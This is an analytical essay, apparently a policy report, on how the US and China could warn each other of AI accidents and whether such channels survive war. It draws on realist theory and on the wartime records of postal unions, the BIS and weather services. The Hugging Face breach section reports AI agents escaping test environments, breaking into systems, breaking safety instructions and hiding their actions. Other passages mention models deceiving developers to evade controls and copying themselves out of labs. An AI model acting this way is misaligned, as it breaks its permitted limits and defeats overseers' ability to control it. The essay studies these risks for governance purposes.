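| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
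| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the event |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news made with AI | Escalate | Repeated, cross-border and hard to reverse |
| A network linked to Russian military intelligence planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Repeated, cross-border and hard to reverse |

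The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI's part was clear, but some of the other results are doubtful. Neither the Grok images nor the ChatGPT case scored above level 3 in any category of harm when Gomez and colleagues used a scale with numerical definitions, so they had to judge the total harm to escalate these cases. It is also unclear which of the three immediate conditions the espionage case met. American and Chinese assessors could easily disagree, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that others might judge the ten cases differently.

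Their argument against waiting for confirmed harm is more convincing. They point out that under California's AI safety law, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only once it has led to death, injury or property damage. The European Union's AI Act also makes harm a condition in most cases. But a developer who sees someone copying the weights will probably not see what the thief does with them months later on other computers, and the victims of a later attack may not know which model the attacker used. If the duty to report begins only when someone connects the theft to the attack, the best chance to prevent the damage has already passed.

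Gomez and colleagues would therefore require a warning before harm occurs when there is little time to act, when severe and irreversible damage is likely without action, and when nobody can see both the danger and its results. Health rules work this way for smallpox, where a single case is enough to require a warning. They found only one trigger in the California law that needs no confirmed harm, and it applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

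They also found that developers hold most of the early evidence but have the least reason to report it. A promise between governments therefore depends on the reporting rules each government imposes on its own companies.

Washington and Beijing could not adopt the eight criteria unchanged. In the espionage case, the American duty officer would be warning the government accused of the attack. The military exclusion would rule out the false chatbot report about a Chinese cargo ship in spring 2026, though one military might want to explain that sort of mistake to the other. The ChatGPT case has no beginning or end, so an alert about it would never stop. For such continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose tracking rates and reporting abnormal changes, which a regular exchange of statistics would handle better than an emergency line.

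### The Hugging Face breach as a test

OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in summer 2026, after Gomez and colleagues had chosen their ten cases, so the breach is a useful test of their criteria. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes it in general terms. Researchers had warned that loss of control could result from a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and all three had now come together in a real system. The panel criticised lapses in basic cybersecurity, but was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

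AI plainly caused the breach, and no military exclusion applied. The third criterion is harder to apply because it is debatable whether OpenAI lost control, which the panel defines by whether people can still reliably direct, constrain or stop the system. The agents escaped their test environments, so for a time OpenAI did not constrain them, but people did eventually stop them. An assessor who gave more weight to the escape would escalate at once. An assessor who gave more weight to the fact that people stopped the agents would move on to the later criteria and probably issue only an alert, because the breach exposed a weakness that other laboratories might share.

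Either way, a protocol based on these criteria would have required the United States to share some information with China. Chinese companies publish many of their models on Hugging Face, and a prompt warning would have let them replace their access keys and check whether an intruder had altered their files.

Washington had no obligation to notify Beijing, because the incident channel did not exist in July. Even if it had, a breach at a private company might not have met the American test of a national security threat. Under a protocol that required a first message within hours of the company discovering the breach, Beijing would have heard in July instead of waiting until September for the panel's brief.

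American rules do not yet require reporting that quickly. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Even if the agents' concealment had met the law's criteria for reportable deception, the report would have gone to a state office with no duty to inform anyone in Beijing.

### Plans on file before the crisis

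China's domestic deadlines are much shorter. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure there have had to report significant cybersecurity incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four. The government's revised national emergency plan of February 2025 also lists AI risks alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. These rules provide information to Chinese officials, not to Washington. But because of them, a Chinese duty officer would often know about an accident sooner than an American one, so the same short deadline for both countries would require more change from the United States.

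Planning for joint use of such arrangements is recent. In May 2026, RAND published a paper on contingency frameworks for US-China cooperation on AI assurance and security. Mengesha (2026) had already set out a more general scheme in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Mengesha argued that AI companies have detailed plans for preventing accidents but few for coordinating with others afterwards, and that in a crisis they would hold the most important conversations for the first time, or without knowing how the others were thinking.

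The remedy would be a registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as one in which a model copies itself out of a laboratory but fails to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is. Companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each file a plan that says which signs would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans to find gaps. It could reward good plans with access to public computing power, and firms that failed to act when their own triggers were met could forfeit a bond.

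Mengesha cites experiments based on climate policy in which players had to contribute jointly to avoid a catastrophe. When players did not know the threshold for catastrophe, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it to succeed. If governments behave similarly, a vague trigger confuses duty officers and also gives each government less reason to prepare, because it cannot count on the other to act.

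The United States and China have no higher authority that could hold their bonds or withhold rewards. They could still agree on a set of scenarios and exchange the parts of their plans that say when each would call and what it would ask for, while keeping the rest secret. Mengesha thinks openness about plans may help a good deal even without a legal commitment. Companies resist fixed triggers because vagueness gives managers freedom and bargaining power, and governments have the same reason to resist. False alarms would also damage the sender's credibility, so the two sides would need to revise the triggers after each drill.

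### A line that works in a conflict

An emergency plan is of little use if governments cannot reach each other. An attacker might have cut the line, or the AI accident itself might have knocked out the network. CATALINK, proposed by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit where Kelly and colleagues work, is intended for such conditions. It aims to prevent conflicts from starting or escalating by giving governments a resilient global communications system.

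The institute developed the idea for leaders of nuclear-armed states. Simple devices would send short encrypted messages over a network with several kinds of radio link and many relay points, so messages could still get through if one route failed. Several countries could join, so a third government could pass on a message. The design would be open to inspection, which would matter to any Chinese official who remembered the rigged Swiss encryption machines.

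For AI accidents, simplicity is probably the most valuable feature. A runaway agent skilled at hacking might be able to read or forge messages on an ordinary government network, but it would have fewer ways into a small separate device that only handles text. Such a device could carry a list of network addresses and a request to block them, but not large files of technical evidence.

### Alerts that look like tricks or expose weakness

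A government that receives an alert has reason to be suspicious, because the sender might be inventing an accident to make its rival shut down data centres, or disguising a deliberate attack as the work of a runaway agent. Confirming that the alert came from the other government doesn't rule out either possibility, because that government could be lying.

Whether a recipient acts on an alert depends heavily on what the sender requests. Suppose that a runaway agent would do 100 units of harm. Blocking a list of addresses would do 2 units, shutting down a large data centre would do 60, and either would stop the agent from doing any harm. Blocking is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is genuine exceeds 2%, while the shutdown requires more than 60%. An official who thought the odds were even would block the addresses but leave the data centre running. The figures are invented, but they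 suggest that a protocol should start with reversible, low-harm steps that a suspicious recipient would still take. If the recipient's engineers then found the agent at those addresses, the case for more disruptive steps would be stronger, though a sender could stage that evidence too.

The sender worries that an alert will reveal to the rival that a laboratory has lost track of a system, and perhaps that its defenders are busy. The sender can limit what the rival learns by describing what the agent is doing and how to block it, but not how it escaped. However, if the rival's laboratories have the same flaw, this alert would not help them fix it. The sender could explain the flaw in a second message after repairing its own systems.

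Staying silent about an AI accident is also dangerous for the state that should be giving the warning. Tsinghua CISS warned that where mistrust is already deep, a rival could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. If an American AI agent were attacking Chinese hospitals, Washington would have an urgent, selfish reason to explain that nobody had ordered it. That reason is much weaker when the accident stays inside one country, or when officials believe they can fix it before anyone notices. In those cases a government can conceal the accident with little immediate risk, and a rival would struggle to prove that it had broken the protocol.

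## The case that no design survives a major war

Every step in such a protocol becomes harder once the two governments are at war. Some sceptics think that no safety arrangement between rivals would last through a great-power war, however carefully its designers had delinked, hosted, duplicated or rehearsed it. Most of their premises come from realism, the school of international relations that explains what states do mainly by their power and their fear of one another. The main realist texts are older than modern AI. They give reasons to expect very little cooperation during a war, though they do not claim that war ends all of it.

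### Who gains more

Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, assumes that no authority stands above states, that every state has some means of attacking others, that none can be certain what the others intend, that all want above all to survive, and that they act strategically to survive. A government in that position cannot judge a deal only by its own gain, because its partner could turn a larger gain into military strength.

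Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, called states "defensive positionalists". Not all of them want to dominate, but all of them fear that a partner will pull ahead. He put this into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is what a state gains from a deal, and W is what its partner gains. The coefficient k measures how much the state minds its partner gaining more, and U is what the deal is worth to the state after allowing for that difference.

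Suppose an exchange of safety methods would bring the United States a gain of 3 and China a gain of 4. In Grieco's model, the United States subtracts the gap between the two gains, multiplied by k, from its own gain. If k is 0.5, the exchange is worth 2.5 to the United States, which accepts. If k is 5, the exchange is worth minus 2, and the United States refuses it despite the gain of 3. Grieco expected k to be higher when the partner is a long-standing adversary, when the subject is security, and when a state can easily turn the gains into power elsewhere. Exchanges of many AI safety methods between the two countries meet all three conditions in peacetime, and a war would raise k further.

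Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, replied that relative gains matter a great deal in some conditions and hardly at all in others. They cited Duncan Snidal's finding that relative gains have little effect when joint benefits are large or more than two states are involved. Robert Powell had found that they matter less when a state would lose more than it gained by attacking. Grieco was not persuaded by Snidal's model, and in a 1993 exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, he, Powell and Snidal disagreed over whether the model's assumptions simply avoided the realist argument.

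Most of these reassurances would not hold in a war between the United States and China, because it would have two main parties and force would already be in use. Keohane and Martin accept that institutions are insignificant in a world of only two states whose interests conflict completely. But even enemies' interests rarely conflict on everything, and Grieco's formula allows for that. If both sides gain equally from a deal, the gap is zero and even a large k makes no difference.

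### Rules that follow power

Mearsheimer's second argument is that the strongest states write the rules to suit themselves, so institutions mostly mirror the balance of power and matter only at the margins. He credits the peace in Cold War Europe to the balance between the two blocs, and describes NATO as basically an American tool for managing that balance. If he is right, the US-China incident channel will last only while both governments find it useful, and neither a well-designed charter nor a headquarters in Geneva would keep it open after that.

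Keohane and Martin asked why, in that case, governments invest so much money and reputation in institutions. They noted that Mearsheimer had predicted in 1990 that NATO might fall apart without the Soviet threat, yet five years later it was expanding. Ruggie (1995) added that American leaders after the Second World War, though also concerned with power, pursued institutional aims despite realist opposition. All of this evidence concerns allies or peacetime.

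The same is true of the wartime case the two sides argued over. During the Falklands War of 1982, Britain made concessions on the European Community's budget and farm policy to persuade its reluctant partners in the Community to keep their sanctions on Argentina. Keohane and Martin believe the Community made that bargain possible, while Mearsheimer thinks Britain could have struck it anyway. We can learn little about belligerents from either answer, because Argentina was the target of the cooperation and had no part in it.

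Keohane and Martin's argument about information applies more directly to enemies. Realists say that governments must plan for the worst because they cannot know what others intend. Such planning is expensive, so realists should value anything that reduces the uncertainty, including an institution that supplies reliable facts. Each belligerent would have to be able to check the facts it received, because neither would take the other's word.

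### A shorter future

Governments often keep promises because they expect to need the other side again. Mearsheimer observes that a military betrayal can destroy the betrayed state, leaving it no chance to retaliate. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, raise a similar problem for AI. A state that became overwhelmingly powerful would no longer depend on good relations with others, so fear of damaging its reputation might not restrain it. Its leaders' intentions could also change once domination was within reach. A rival might therefore believe that a promise was sincere and still not rely on it.

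In the earlier example, a loss of 1 in every future period was worth 4, enough to deter a government that could gain 3 by cheating. If war leaves only a 60% chance each period that the arrangement will survive to the next, the weight on the next period falls from 0.8 to 0.48, and the same future loss is worth about 0.9. An agreement would then hold only if governments could gain very little by cheating.

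But enemies still deal with each other during a war, sometimes every day. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod described quiet sectors of the Western Front in the First World War where opposing soldiers avoided shooting to kill because they would face the same men the next morning. The practice broke down after commanders ordered regular raids. So an expectation of further contact can survive inside a great-power war, but superiors with different concerns can destroy it.

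### Secrecy

Wartime governments hide their capabilities, and a report about an AI accident would reveal some of them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works, including Jeffrey Ding's study of when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. Sharing the more complex technologies took close technical cooperation and a good deal of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. States at war with each other would have almost no such trust.

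Other works in Hatz's review suggest that secrecy achieves less than governments hope. Toby Ord described how Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, and argued that key ideas about AI would leak even from a laboratory guarded as closely as Los Alamos. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argued that secrecy can also badly damage an organisation's own deliberation. If they are right, a limited disclosure may do a government less harm than its officials suppose, because the enemy may already know what is disclosed. Officials might still refuse to allow it, since the United States maintained its secrecy about the bomb throughout the war despite the spies.

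### If AI could decide the war

The sceptics' last premise is specific to AI. Patell and Guest use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a position that would let a state get its way by every form of power and that it could keep indefinitely. A government that thought AI might provide this advantage would see itself as having the most to lose from restraint during a war, when pausing a promising but dangerous system could mean defeat.

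Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, since its holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a bearable level. But leaders would act on what they believed was possible. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that Trump has already proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

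Rendall and colleagues reply mainly that a race could have no winner. Besides the familiar dangers of falling behind and provoking a war, they warn that humans could lose control to far more intelligent systems. No state would gain if its rival's laboratory let such a system escape. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) had earlier concluded in *Against Racing to AGI* that the leading states' incentives favour cooperation overall, provided they come to understand the risks.

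A realist can accept this reply because it rests on states' desire to survive, which realists consider their most basic motive. Mearsheimer expects states to cooperate against a common enemy, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union did so in the Second World War. An AI system that threatened both belligerents could be such an enemy.

The argument is weaker for accidents that would hurt one side more than the other. If a warning would spare each belligerent a loss of 10, Grieco's formula makes it worth 10 to the sender whatever the value of k. If the accident would instead cause the sender a loss of 10 and the enemy a loss of 20, the warning is worth 10 − 10k, so the sender does better to keep quiet and accept its own loss once k exceeds 1. A state might welcome a runaway agent that mainly wrecked its enemy's power grid.

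Governments would also weigh the risk of losing control of an AI system against the risk of losing the war. For example, careful development might leave a state with a 60% chance of defeat, while rushing would cut this to 30% but add a 10% chance of losing control. Rushing would then be the better choice unless losing control was more than three times as bad as defeat. A scientist who thinks losing control could end the human species would hold back, but a leader who doubts that estimate and expects defeat to end the regime might still rush.

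These figures are invented, but they suggest that the shared interest is a firmer basis for warnings than for limits on development. A government can warn its enemy about an escaped system without slowing its own programme, but it could lose the war if it limits development.

### Three kinds of scepticism

People who accept some or all of these premises can draw different conclusions, the strongest being that no design survives a major war. The premises do not establish this, because they allow deals in which both sides gain about equally and neither could gain much by cheating. A single safety arrangement that kept working between opponents in a great-power war would refute this general claim.

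A more careful sceptic accepts that some restraint survives but argues that each side would have chosen it anyway, so the institution adds nothing. The soldiers in Axelrod's quiet sectors restrained themselves without a treaty or secretariat. Likewise, each government already has its own reasons to keep its AI systems under control. To show that an institution matters, Mearsheimer rightly asks for cases of cooperation that fear of cheating would have prevented without it.

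That test leaves out what Keohane and Martin call the coordination problem. Two enemies may both want a way to pass on warnings but lack a shared protocol, which neither can set up alone and both would struggle to negotiate after the fighting started. An institution could help even if it couldn't compel either side. Enemies can also improvise through a neutral embassy, so the institution would mainly add speed, which matters a good deal when software is spreading by the hour.

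The third conclusion is that a channel insulated from the conflict would do harm. It might leak technology to the enemy. It might also lull one side into lowering its guard. Trade with Germany may have helped do this to the Soviet Union, whose trains were still delivering raw materials to Germany in the last hours before the German invasion of June 1941. Or the channel might give the enemy hostages. The British physicist James Chadwick was working in Berlin when war broke out in 1914, and the Germans interned him until the war ended.

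This objection is serious for some designs and minor for others. A joint testing laboratory would expose both technology and people to the enemy. A warning line between two national offices would put nobody within the enemy's reach and could reveal fairly little, but its users could still become complacent if they took silence as proof that nothing was wrong. Each government would have to keep watching for accidents itself, as though the line did not exist.

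### The value of surviving less than a war

A design could fail in a great-power war and still be worth building. US-China military talks stopped for about 15 months after August 2022, and official talks on AI later lapsed for 28 months. The two countries were not at war in either period, so most of the sceptics' premises did not apply. An arrangement that halved both gaps would have provided nearly two more years of contact.

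Earlier cooperation could also help during and after a war that ended it. Engineers who had learned a better way to test a model would still know it, and after the war officials could restart cooperation using the definitions and procedures already agreed.

A sceptic can fairly answer that governments are most likely to rush dangerous AI systems into use during a war, so a design that works only at other times would miss much of the danger. How much depends on what share of the risk of losing control of them arises in wartime, which nobody knows.

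### Evidence that would count

Grieco proposed testing rival theories on the cases where each is least likely to succeed. For the theory that institutions help states cooperate, he suggested military dealings between the Cold War blocs. Cooperation between states at war is even harder, so successes there should be stronger evidence for the theory.

| Premise | Can history test it? | What would count against it |
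|---|---|---|
| War makes relative gains outweigh joint ones | Yes | Technical bodies that kept serving both sides, even when one benefited more |
| Institutions bind powerful states very little | Partly, since it requires a judgement about what states would have done anyway | Neutral organisations that kept their access because of agreed rules, when a belligerent had the power and a motive to shut them out |
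| Expectations of future dealings shrink too far to sustain promises | Yes | Belligerents that kept reciprocal promises when defeat was near |
| Survival requires secrecy | Yes | States that reported an emergency although it cost them trade, prestige or security |
| AI may decide the war | No, because it is a forecast | Technical evidence that nuclear retaliation or other countermeasures would still work against a state with far better AI |

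Some of this evidence would be easy to overrate. If a body kept working because its task had no military value, its survival would be weak evidence that AI safety cooperation could survive too. A state that reported an emergency in peacetime might have kept quiet in a war.

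## Does technical work protect an institution? The international unions in two world wars

Technical and administrative cooperation may be the kind most likely to outlast a war between the states involved. In 1943 David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political scientist working in Britain, published *A Working Peace System*, a short plan for the peace after the Second World War. It became the best-known text of functionalism, the theory that cooperation on technical tasks can grow and last where political cooperation fails. Advice to Washington and Beijing to keep their AI talks "technical" relies on some version of this theory.

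### Let the task decide

Mitrany thought planners should begin with a job that several countries need done rather than a constitution for the world. The job would settle who joined the organisation and what powers it had. Railways would need an organisation for each continent, and aviation one for the whole world. Governments would have little to fear, because each would hand over a narrow task and keep its general authority. Officials who worked together every day would form habits of cooperation that would spread to other tasks. According to *David Mitrany (1888–1975)* (1998), the people who worked on the UN Charter took account of his ideas, particularly when they set up the UN's specialised agencies. Rosenboim (2013), in *The International Thought of David Mitrany*, argues that his theory can also explain what companies and other private bodies might contribute to cooperation.

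Mitrany wanted to prevent the next war, and he did not promise that technical bodies would keep working during one. But his reasoning suggests that they should be hard to shut down, since a government gains little by stopping a useful service that has nothing to do with its quarrel. *Technical multilateralism and the Universal Postal Union*, an article on the website of the UN agency that coordinates international mail, makes this argument for the present day, holding that countries keep such channels open because being cut off would harm them too much, not because they are friends.

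Ernst Haas revised the theory in *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), a study of the International Labour Organization. He rejected Mitrany's separation of technical work from political power. In his view, experts get their way when governments, unions or companies see an advantage in it, and cooperation spreads to a new subject only if those groups expect to gain there too. On this account, a technical body will survive a rupture if powerful people on both sides still want what it supplies, but its experts' good habits will not be enough to save it.

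The main objection to functionalism is that deciding what counts as technical is itself political. Even international postage rates, which seem highly technical and which postal experts had managed for decades, became a political matter once enough American businesses were losing money. In October 2018 the Trump administration gave notice that the United States would leave the postal union, largely because the union's rates made it cheap to send small parcels from China to American customers. The United States stayed after the members agreed, in September 2019, to let it set its own rates.

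### The Bern bureaus and the First World War

European states founded the telegraph union in 1865, and the postal union followed in 1874. Each had a permanent office in Bern, called the International Bureau, which collected and distributed information from the members. The postal bureau's publications included an alphabetical list of all the world's post offices, according to LONSEA's *International Bureau of the Universal Postal Union*. For a long time, its staff consisted of a director and a handful of assistants. The Swiss government controlled the telegraph bureau directly, and its head was always Swiss until the Second World War, according to *Swiss Specialties* by Balbi, Fari and colleagues.

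Member countries paid for the postal bureau according to which of seven classes they were in, with larger and richer countries paying more. Switzerland advanced the money each year and recovered it from the others afterwards, so the bureau did not have to close if a country at war paid late.

The First World War stopped the work that required members to meet and agree. A postal congress due in Madrid in 1914 did not open until October 1920. According to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), as the telegraph union is now called, the union continued its technical work but held no international meeting until 1925. The war also interrupted so much traffic that the postal union could not maintain uniform rates (Proschmann 2022, *Creating the ‘New Europe’ through Postal Services*). The telegraph union did not protect the telegraph network either. Britain and Germany were both members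 when Britain cut Germany's cables in August 1914.

Enemy countries stopped exchanging ordinary mail directly, but prisoners of war could still write home through neutral countries. The 1907 Hague rules on land warfare exempted their letters and parcels from postage in every country along the way. Switzerland paid to transport and sort much of this mail. Swiss Post carried several hundred million free items for prisoners and internees in the two world wars. During the First World War, one newspaper put the cost to the country at 20 million francs.

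The warring states allowed prisoners' mail because each held the other's soldiers and wanted news of its own. They also abused it. In the Second World War, British intelligence exchanged coded letters with prisoners in Germany and hid maps and compasses in parcels. German censors searched for both, but the mail continued. A service that both sides want can apparently survive a fair amount of cheating, at least when each side can inspect what comes in.

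### The unions from 1939 to 1945

A political dispute divided the postal union at its congress in Buenos Aires in spring 1939, a few months before the Second World War. German delegates claimed to represent the Czechoslovak territories that Germany had taken over, but the new agreement still listed them as independent. Germany, Italy, Spain and Hungary did not sign it. Proschmann found that the German post office had not wanted this break, but that Hitler had ordered it. The post office still applied the new agreement's terms with countries that were not hostile. This is good evidence for Mitrany's argument, because officials kept a technical arrangement working after their leader had rejected the treaty, though only with allies and neutrals.

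In 1940 both unions officially suspended their activities, and only their two bureaus in Bern kept working (Henrich-Franke and Laborie, 2018, *European Union for and by Communication Networks*). The postal bureau still passed on notices from national post offices and handled small services such as reply coupons, which let a sender prepay a reply from abroad. Censors interfered with the bureau's own mail, so it asked the Swiss foreign ministry to arrange special protection. The telecommunication bureau cancelled a conference planned for Rome in 1942.

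Civilians in enemy countries could still reach each other indirectly. People in Britain could write to relatives in German-held territory through the travel agency Thomas Cook, which used a post-office box in neutral Lisbon. Censors read the letters, and the two sides' postal services never had to deal with each other.

The bureaus may have survived partly because few people noticed them. The historian Richard John, in a chapter of Brendebach, Herzer and Tworek's *International Organizations and the Media in the Nineteenth and Twentieth Centuries* (2018), argues that the postal union was obscure largely because its administrators avoided publicity, fearing it would draw them into great-power rivalries. They also regulated the form of the mail but not its content. An AI safety office could copy that restraint more easily than it could avoid publicity, since presidents already discuss AI safety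 at summits.

### A technical union for one side

German and Italian engineers tried to fill the gap left by the unions' suspension. They met in Bolzano in November 1940 and considered a European working group to continue the telecommunication union's work on equipment standards. They also hoped to weaken British and American manufacturers. Hitler insisted on a formal international organisation instead, partly for propaganda. In October 1942, 14 administrations from 13 countries founded the European Postal and Telecommunications Union in Vienna.

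Most of its discussions were technical. Its experts even included Britain in their plans for a postwar European telephone network. But common standards also had a military use, because manufacturers that made fewer types of civilian equipment had more capacity for military equipment.

Friedrich Risch, a director general in the German post office, changed his description of the union to suit his purpose. In April 1943 he wanted the Foreign Office to allow a committee meeting, so he argued that the union had political importance because it showed Germany's enemies that Europe was united. Later, as the war went against Germany, he told the same official that a committee meeting was a purely technical affair, though the engineers were doing much the same work as before.

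Some personal ties survived the war. In 1948, when Germany was not officially represented in the international talks, European engineers informally asked Helmut Bornemann for his views on the future telephone network. Bornemann had handled telecommunications for Germany in the Vienna union and had kept in touch with these engineers during the war. Henrich-Franke and Laborie therefore see the union as a link between European cooperation before and after the war.

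This is less encouraging for rivals, because the technical cooperation that flourished during the war took place inside one bloc. In a war between the United States and China, WAICO and the network of AI institutes could both keep working, each within its own bloc, without passing any warnings between the two sides.

### The bank in Basel

Officials from enemy states did keep working together at one institution, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel. Governments created it in 1930 to handle Germany's reparations for the First World War. By 1939 it mainly served central banks, whose governors met there every month. When war broke out, the board stopped meeting and made decisions by letter, but the managers stayed. An American president, Thomas McKittrick, worked with a French general manager and a German deputy while their countries were at war.

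In December 1939 the bank sent its members a set of neutrality rules, which BIS's *Introductory note on the Bank for International Settlements, 1930-1945* (1997) reproduces. It would not do business for one country at war in an enemy's market or currency, or hold one country's gold in its own name on enemy territory. These rules made the bank acceptable to both sides but left it with little to do. Its foreign exchange turnover fell from 348 million Swiss gold francs in 1939-40 to 4 million in 1943-44.

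The international postal accounts show how narrow the surviving service was. In 1938 the bank began settling debts between national post offices by moving gold between their central banks' accounts. It continued almost to the end of the war, but settled no debts between Germany and a country it was fighting. BIS's *Note on gold operations involving the Bank for International Settlements* (1997) lists every such payment by the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. On 7 May 1940 the Reichsbank paid Belgium 33.6 kilograms of gold. Germany invaded Belgium three days later, and the payments ended. From 1942 until January 1945, the Reichsbank paid only Hungary, Slovakia and Sweden.

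### What it cost to stay open

The bank made its most notorious decision in March 1939, before the war. Days after German troops occupied Prague, the Czechoslovak National Bank ordered BIS to transfer 23.1 tonnes of gold in London to the Reichsbank. BIS obeyed, and the Reichsbank had emptied the London account by the end of the month. The order later turned out to have been given under duress. Formally, it was a customer's instruction about its own gold, and BIS would have had to make a political judgement to refuse it. By treating the order as routine banking, BIS helped Germany take the reserves of a country it had just occupied.

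The bank also had a financial reason not to offend Germany. In September 1939 more than half of its assets were in German investments left over from the reparations scheme. The Reichsbank kept paying interest on them throughout the war, mostly in gold. Allied investigators later found that about 3.7 tonnes of the gold BIS had received from Germany came from the central banks of the Netherlands, Belgium and Italy. The Prussian Mint had melted down much of it and stamped the new bars with pre-war dates. BIS gave up the same amount of gold in 1948.

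The BIS says it cooperated fully with the investigators. But according to *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets*, a US government report, in October 1945 McKittrick first refused to hand over the bank's records, then promised to cooperate but still did not agree to open its internal files.

In July 1944 the Bretton Woods conference, which planned the post-war monetary system, called for the abolition of the Bank for International Settlements "at the earliest possible moment". European central bankers lobbied to save it, and by early 1948 the plan had been dropped. The bank's directors had also wanted to preserve it in 1939, because they expected to need it for reconstruction. This is some evidence against the sceptics' view that future dealings count for almost nothing in wartime. But an AI warning line has to work during the war itself, whereas central bankers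 could keep the bank nearly idle for six years and then reopen it.

The bank and the postal union both had to decide who could act for an occupied country. The bank blocked dividends to the central banks of Norway and Greece, but from 1941 it paid the Dutch central bank's dividends through the Reichsbank. In a war over Taiwan, an AI safety office would have to decide at once whose reports about the island's data centres to accept. No technical rule could settle that, so its members would need to agree beforehand.

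### Why weather reports became secret

Meteorologists had at least as strong a reason to cooperate as postal officials did, because weather crosses borders and forecasters need observations from the places it is coming from. National weather services had worked together through the International Meteorological Organization since the 1870s, but enemy states stopped exchanging weather reports with each other in both world wars.

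The loss of weather reports in the First World War also hurt neutral countries. Norway lost access to British reports, so the physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes and his colleagues set up a dense network of Norwegian stations in 1918. Its observations helped them discover weather fronts. When the next war began in September 1939, the BBC stopped broadcasting forecasts until 1945. The meteorologists' organisation had a small secretariat in neutral Lausanne, much like the bureaus in Bern, but this did not keep enemies exchanging reports.

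Weather reports were too useful in war for enemies to keep sharing them. Bomber crews, convoys and invasion fleets all depended on forecasts. The Allies had more to lose from sharing because Europe's weather mostly comes from the west, and they controlled most of the North Atlantic, where they could observe it first. Germany sent ships, submarines and landing parties to collect its own observations. In October 1943, a German submarine crew set up an automatic weather station on the coast of Labrador.

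In June 1944, Allied forecasters predicted a short break in the stormy weather, and General Eisenhower launched the Normandy landings on the 6th. German commanders had fewer weather reports from the Atlantic and thought an invasion unlikely in such conditions. In Grieco's terms, Germany would have gained more than the Allies from exchanging weather reports, and in wartime that was reason enough for the Allies to refuse.

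### What the survivors had in common

| Activity | Neutral office or carrier | Needed by both sides during the war | Military value | Enemies had to meet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postal and telegraph notices | Yes | Yes | Low | No | Continued on a smaller scale |
| Prisoners' mail | Yes | Yes | Low, despite some smuggling | No | Continued |
| Postal and telegraph conferences | Yes | Not urgently | Mostly low | Yes | Stopped |
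| Central banking at BIS | Yes | Mainly wanted for afterwards | High, because gold could buy war supplies | No, once directors voted by letter | Bank stayed open but did little business |
| Weather reports | Yes | Yes | High | No | Stopped between enemies |

The activities that continued best had a small neutral office or carrier, provided a service that each side needed, had little military value, and did not require enemies to meet. The weather exchange met every condition except low military value, and it stopped at once. A neutral secretariat and a shared scientific need were therefore not enough. BIS dealt in something of great military value and still stayed open, but only by refusing to do business between enemies. A warning line could not do the same, because its purpose is to carry messages between enemies.

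This evidence supports Haas better than Mitrany. The postal bureau and the weather secretariat both employed specialists with long habits of cooperation, but the belligerents kept only the postal bureau, which helped them without helping the enemy much. They cut off the weather secretariat because its work could decide a battle.

### Post and weather in AI safety

Some parts of AI safety cooperation closely resemble the post. A neutral office could keep a current list of each country's duty desks, circulate changes to the agreed warning form and pass on sealed messages. Its staff would not need to read the messages, just as the postal union did not need to read letters. A few people could do this work, and the host country could advance the money, as Switzerland did for the postal union in Bern.

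Test results for the newest models are more like weather reports. An enemy would learn from them what those systems can do now, in time to plan an attack or a defence. Verification could become just as sensitive, although Bucknall and colleagues considered it one of the safer subjects to share. In wartime, a check on a data centre's computing power could help the enemy choose its targets. Joint testing would also usually require enemies to meet.

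Incident warnings fall somewhere between postal notices and weather reports. The list of addresses to block is much like a postal notice, but an explanation of how the AI agent escaped is closer to a weather report. Delaying the explanation would not necessarily make it safe to share. Last month's weather was of little use to a bomber crew, but an old flaw in an AI system can be exploited until the enemy fixes it. A government at war might prefer to exploit the flaw in its enemy's systems rather than warn about it.

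Information that states share routinely can also become secret as soon as a war starts. Weather services were still exchanging reports in August 1939, as they routinely did, but kept them secret from September. The United States and China could prepare for this by asking their armed forces, in peacetime, which parts of the warning form they would refuse to fill in on the first day of a war. The duty officers could then practise with a shorter form without those parts.

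## Do standards bodies stay open to rivals?

The warning form that duty officers would practise with is a small technical standard, a shared text that lets strangers do a job the same way. Engineers from rival states already write standards together for shipping containers, Wi-Fi and, lately, AI. Their organisations have also faced sanctions and war much more recently than the old unions in Bern.

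### How an international standard is made

The two largest standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both in Geneva. Each has one member per country. The American member of ISO is ANSI, a private non-profit, and the Chinese member is SAC, a government agency. When a member proposes a new standard, the committee for that field votes on whether to develop it. If enough members agree and promise to send experts, a working group writes a draft. Members nominate the experts, who come mostly from companies, universities and government laboratories. The experts are supposed to give their own views rather than their country's.

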